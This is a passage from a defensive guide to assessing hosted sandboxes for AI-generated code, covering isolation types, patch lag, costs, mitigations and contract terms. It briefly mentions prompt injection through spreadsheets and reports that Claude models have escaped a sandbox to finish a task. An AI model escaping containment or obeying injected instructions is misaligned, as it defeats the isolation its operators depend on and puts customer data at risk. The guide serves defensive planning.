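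The project has a test program that customers can run inside a sandbox to check the scores. It can't detect monitoring on the host, and it may report a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel as a program with no isolation. The guide still ranks the program's results above the documentation, so a customer could wrongly give a sound microVM a 0. The seven layers make a good checklist for finding gaps, but customers shouldn't use the scores to choose between two providers.

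### A worked case: spreadsheets for 40,000 runs a day

The firm in this example is invented, and so are the three offers it compares. Only the prices come from real providers.

The firm's customers upload spreadsheets of sales figures and ask questions about them. An AI model writes a Python script to answer each question, and the firm runs it in a hosted sandbox with 2 virtual processors and 4 GiB of memory. The firm does 40,000 three-minute runs a day, which total 2,000 sandbox-hours, or 4,000 processor-hours. The scripts can use only packages that the firm has checked.

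On the requirements form, the firm answers yes to question 1 because outsiders' files reach the model, and yes to question 5 because the spreadsheets name people and show what they bought. All three offers use shared machines, so question 6 raises the level to "hostile".

The firm can lower the level by putting less data in the sandbox. Its application replaces names and account numbers with codes before each run and restores them in the answer. The firm decides that losing the remaining figures would be embarrassing but not seriously harmful. Its answer to question 5 therefore becomes no, and the level drops to "elevated". If the spreadsheets contained medical notes, replacing the names would probably not be enough, and the firm would need reserved machines or an offer that meets the "hostile" level.

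| | Hardened container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the barrier that "elevated" requires? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daily cost | $331 | About $285 to $415 | $331, or about $255 to $682 with billing for active use |
| Serious flaws a year × patch lag | 4 × 2 days | 1 × 7 days | 2 × 14 days |
| Days exposed a year | 8 | 7 | 28 |
| Spreadsheets one escape would reach | About 4 at once, 2,000 over a day | The same | The same |
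| Spreadsheets one stolen token would reach | 3.6 million, or 1 if the token is narrow | The same | The same |

#### Where the costs come from

E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* lists $0.0504 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.0162 for each GiB of memory, whether or not the code uses them. The firm would pay $201.60 a day for processors and $129.60 for memory, or about $121,000 a year in total. LogRocket reports the same rates for Daytona, whose default is a container, so the firm would save nothing by accepting weaker isolation.

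LogRocket gives no hourly rate for Modal, which sells gVisor sandboxes, but it estimates that two example workloads would cost $36 a month for 250 active hours and $426 a month for 3,000. Both imply about 14 cents an hour, or $285 a day for the firm. LogRocket doesn't make clear whether these bills include memory. If they don't, adding memory at E2B's rate brings the daily total to about $415.

Vercel charges $0.128 for each hour that a processor is working and, according to LogRocket, $0.0212 per GB-hour for memory throughout the run. The firm would pay about $682 a day if its scripts kept both processors busy the whole time, but only $255 if they were busy a sixth of the time. Vercel is cheaper than E2B only if the processors are busy for less than about 32% of each run. A script that waits while the model decides on the next step may well stay below that, so the firm should measure how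 busy its scripts keep the processors.

List prices also change. In March 2026, Vercel's page listed memory at twice that rate, and memory alone would then have cost the firm more than E2B's entire charge.

The firm also has to check how many sandboxes it can run at once. It needs 83 on average, but about 200 if all its customers work in the same ten hours of the day. E2B's price calculator includes 100 in the $150-a-month Pro plan, so the firm would have to buy more capacity or move to an Enterprise plan. Huynh's *E2B Pricing Explained*, a guide published by a competitor, describes the Enterprise plan as a one-year commitment with a minimum of $3,000 a month. The firm would spend more than the minimum anyway, but a one-year commitment makes it harder to leave a provider that stops patching.

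#### How many days the firm is exposed

Exposed days are the number of serious flaws in a year multiplied by the provider's patch lag, with overlapping days counted once. The table's figures are assumptions based loosely on 2026. For microVMs, they allow for two flaws a year, one like PwnEscape and one in the VMM. gVisor had no published escape in the period studied, but it still depends on the host's kernel, so the table allows for one flaw. Containers expose much more of that kernel, and the table's figure of four flaws a year may be too low.

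The patch lag affects the result as much as the type of isolation does. If the microVM provider patched within a week, the exposure would fall from 28 days to 14. The lag for one Firecracker flaw in E2B's self-hosted version was at least 44 days, and a lag of 44 days would raise the exposure to 88. The calculation leaves out the time before a fix exists, when even the fastest provider is exposed.

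The days aren't equally dangerous, because hostile code can attack the host's kernel more directly from a container than from gVisor or a microVM.

#### What an attacker would reach

The type of isolation affects how likely an escape is, but has little effect on what the attacker finds on the host. If each provider spreads the firm's work over 20 hosts, an attacker on one host can read about four spreadsheets at any moment. About 2,000 spreadsheets pass through each host in a day, so the number exposed depends mainly on how quickly the provider notices the escape.

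A stolen token can be far worse. Suppose the firm keeps spreadsheets for 90 days and gives every sandbox a token for the whole store. One malicious script could then read 3.6 million files, including the original names, without escaping its sandbox. If each token opens only the coded copy for that run and expires after five minutes, the script gets only the one file it could already read. The firm should make this change whichever offer it chooses.

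#### Which offer to choose

The container fails the requirement and has no price or speed advantage to offset this. Daytona advertises a start in under 90 milliseconds, but LogRocket measured 742 milliseconds until the first command had run, compared with 717 for E2B's microVM.

Of the other two, the firm should try gVisor first, because it has fewer exposed days at a similar price. It should run about a thousand old jobs in both sandboxes and compare the outputs and run times. If the scripts take 20% longer in gVisor, the lower estimate of its cost rises to $342 a day and the possible saving disappears. If important jobs fail, the firm should choose the microVM and ask the provider to shorten its patch lag to a week.

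SharedContext's checklist would reject gVisor here because it requires a score of 4 for all generated code. The rule is reasonable if the microVM provider patches quickly, but a microVM left unpatched for two weeks isn't clearly safer than a gVisor sandbox patched in one.

### If strangers may submit code

Suppose the firm now lets anyone with a free account upload a Python program. The answer to question 3 becomes yes and the level rises to "hostile". Replacing names with codes no longer lowers the level, and reserved machines would not lower it either, because the firm's own users may now attack one another.

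The exposed days also become more dangerous, because an attacker can wait until somebody publishes an escape, then open an account and submit it the same day. Before, an outsider had to hide instructions in a spreadsheet and hope that the model would write a working attack.

The microVM provider's patch lag of 14 days is too long at this level, so its offer fails unless it agrees to the patch deadlines for hostile code. If it agrees and meets the other conditions for that level, its offer becomes the better choice, since the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum. If it refuses, gVisor with a seven-day lag is safer, though the firm should keep looking for a microVM provider that patches faster.

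The firm should also be ready to close public submissions while its hosts are vulnerable. With the original microVM offer, submissions would be closed for about 28 days a year.

The firm can use the stronger microVM service only for runs submitted by strangers, and give that service no access to customers' spreadsheets. If those runs are 5% of the total, they need 100 sandbox-hours a day, which cost about $17 at E2B's rates. Managing a second provider takes some work, but an escape there would reach none of the firm's confidential data.

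### What the offsetting measures cost

The table applies the main measures to the invented firm. Most providers quote individually for reserved machines, so the table describes that cost without giving a price.

| Measure | What improves | Main cost | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new sandbox for every user or run | One user's files and malware don't reach the next user | About $1 to $5 a day in start-up time | Attacks through the host |
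| Short-lived, narrow credentials | A stolen token opens one file | Development time, and a service that issues tokens and must not fail | Misuse during the run |
| No egress | Code can't send data out directly | The firm has to install every package in advance | Data hidden in the normal output |
| Dedicated hosts | No other tenant can attack from the same machine | Capacity that stands idle outside busy hours | Attacks by the firm's own users |
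| The customer's own cloud account | Other tenants leave the hosts, and the firm can inspect the machines | The provider's fee, the cloud bill and staff who patch | Mistakes by the firm itself |
| A second layer inside the first | An attacker needs an extra step | Slower runs and more settings to maintain | Flaws that affect both layers |

**A new sandbox for every run** adds little overhead in this case. LogRocket measured start times from 0.7 seconds at E2B to 2.8 seconds at Blaxel, another microVM provider. At 40,000 starts a day, that adds 8 to 31 sandbox-hours. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* suggests a clean environment for every command when the code is untrusted, and one per session for ordinary coding agents. A firm whose users work on the same data for an hour could therefore give each user one sandbox for the session and destroy it afterwards.

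**No egress** is a minor restriction if the scripts only calculate. But if a customer asks for sales in euros, a script can't look up the exchange rate, so the application has to fetch it beforehand and put it in the sandbox with the spreadsheet. Someone must also rebuild the image when a package needs a security fix.

**Dedicated hosts** need enough capacity for the busiest hours. If all the work falls within ten hours, the firm needs 400 virtual processors at once. Unless the provider lets it release machines at night, the firm pays for 9,600 processor-hours a day, 2.4 times what it uses.

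With **the customer's own cloud account**, the customer is responsible for patching unless the contract says otherwise. The firm then has to follow security notices, install kernels and restart hosts, including at weekends. If it updates once a month, it installs each fix about 15 days after release on average. Two serious flaws a year would therefore leave it exposed for about 30 days, slightly more than the 28 with the microVM provider. This option suits firms that already have people on call for their servers.

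A second layer is most useful when it can fail without the first failing too. Running the script under an ordinary account inside a microVM takes almost no extra effort and adds a step to attacks that need root in the guest. A policy layer such as OpenShell can control access to files and connections, while the microVM protects the host if the guest's kernel fails.

gVisor inside a microVM gives more protection but adds more delay. Anthropic rates the overhead of its own lightweight sandbox as very low, that of gVisor as medium to high, and that of virtual machines as high. If an inner gVisor made every run 20% longer, the firm would pay about $66 a day more at E2B's rates.

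Human approval of every run isn't practical at this scale, because 40,000 approvals at ten seconds each would take 111 hours of staff time a day. NVIDIA recommends approval for actions that would otherwise break an isolation rule, such as a new network connection, and says that one approval shouldn't cover later attempts. The firm's scripts don't need such exceptions, so the application can block all of these actions.

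### Terms to put in the contract

The answers used to reach the decision may change after the customer signs, so the most important ones belong in the contract. The periods below are suggested starting points for negotiation.

| Term | What it should require | Detail to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changed isolation | Thirty days' written notice before the provider changes the isolation software, its main restrictions or the rule for sharing hosts | The provider may act at once in an emergency but must report the change within a day |
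| Patch deadlines | At "hostile", a temporary protection within two days of a public escape and the permanent fix within a week of its release; at "elevated", the permanent fix within two weeks | The deadline should apply to the last host, and the contract should name the release that starts the clock |
| Incident notice | A report within 24 hours after the provider confirms that somebody reached a host or system that handled the customer's data | The report should cover the affected period, the data at risk and the records the provider searched |
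| Right to test | Permission for the customer to test its own account at any time, with a contact for unexpected results | The underlying cloud company's rules still apply |
| Right to leave | An end to the contract without a penalty if the provider weakens the isolation or repeatedly misses a deadline | The customer needs time to move, and proof that the provider deleted its data and snapshots |

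The right to end the contract early is especially important with a one-year commitment. A 10% credit on the next month's bill would be worth about $1,000 to the example firm, much less than the cost of notifying its customers that someone had gained access to their spreadsheets and read them.

A provider may refuse to change its standard contract for a customer of this size. If it does, the customer should keep the provider's written answers with their dates, sign for the shortest available period, and watch for unannounced changes in the guest's kernel version and reported memory.

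### When to assess again

AI Engineer recommends writing down what the sandbox protects, what the code may do, where the boundary lies, which components the customer trusts and which possible defects remain. A record like this makes it easier to see when a change affects the decision. The customer usually has to repeat only part of the assessment:

- **New users, data or tasks.** Fill in the requirements form again. Letting strangers submit code is the clearest example, but adding payroll files to a service that used to handle only stock lists also counts.
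- **A new way in or out of the sandbox.** Repeat the network and credential tests after adding a shared folder, a proxy, a credential or a way to export files. AI Engineer points out that each of these changes the boundary even if the product keeps its name.
- **A more capable model.** Reconsider question 4 and repeat the tests with the new model. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.
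- **A change at the provider.** Ask about isolation again when the provider has a new owner, moves to another cloud company, or offers a new region or sandbox type that the customer wants to use.
- **A public escape or a missed patch deadline.** Ask for the patch dates and recalculate the exposed days. If the provider can't give them, it no longer meets the rule on patching.

If none of these happens, once a year is enough. One person should be responsible for the list, because a developer who switches to a newer model by editing one line of code may not realise that the change affects the assessment.
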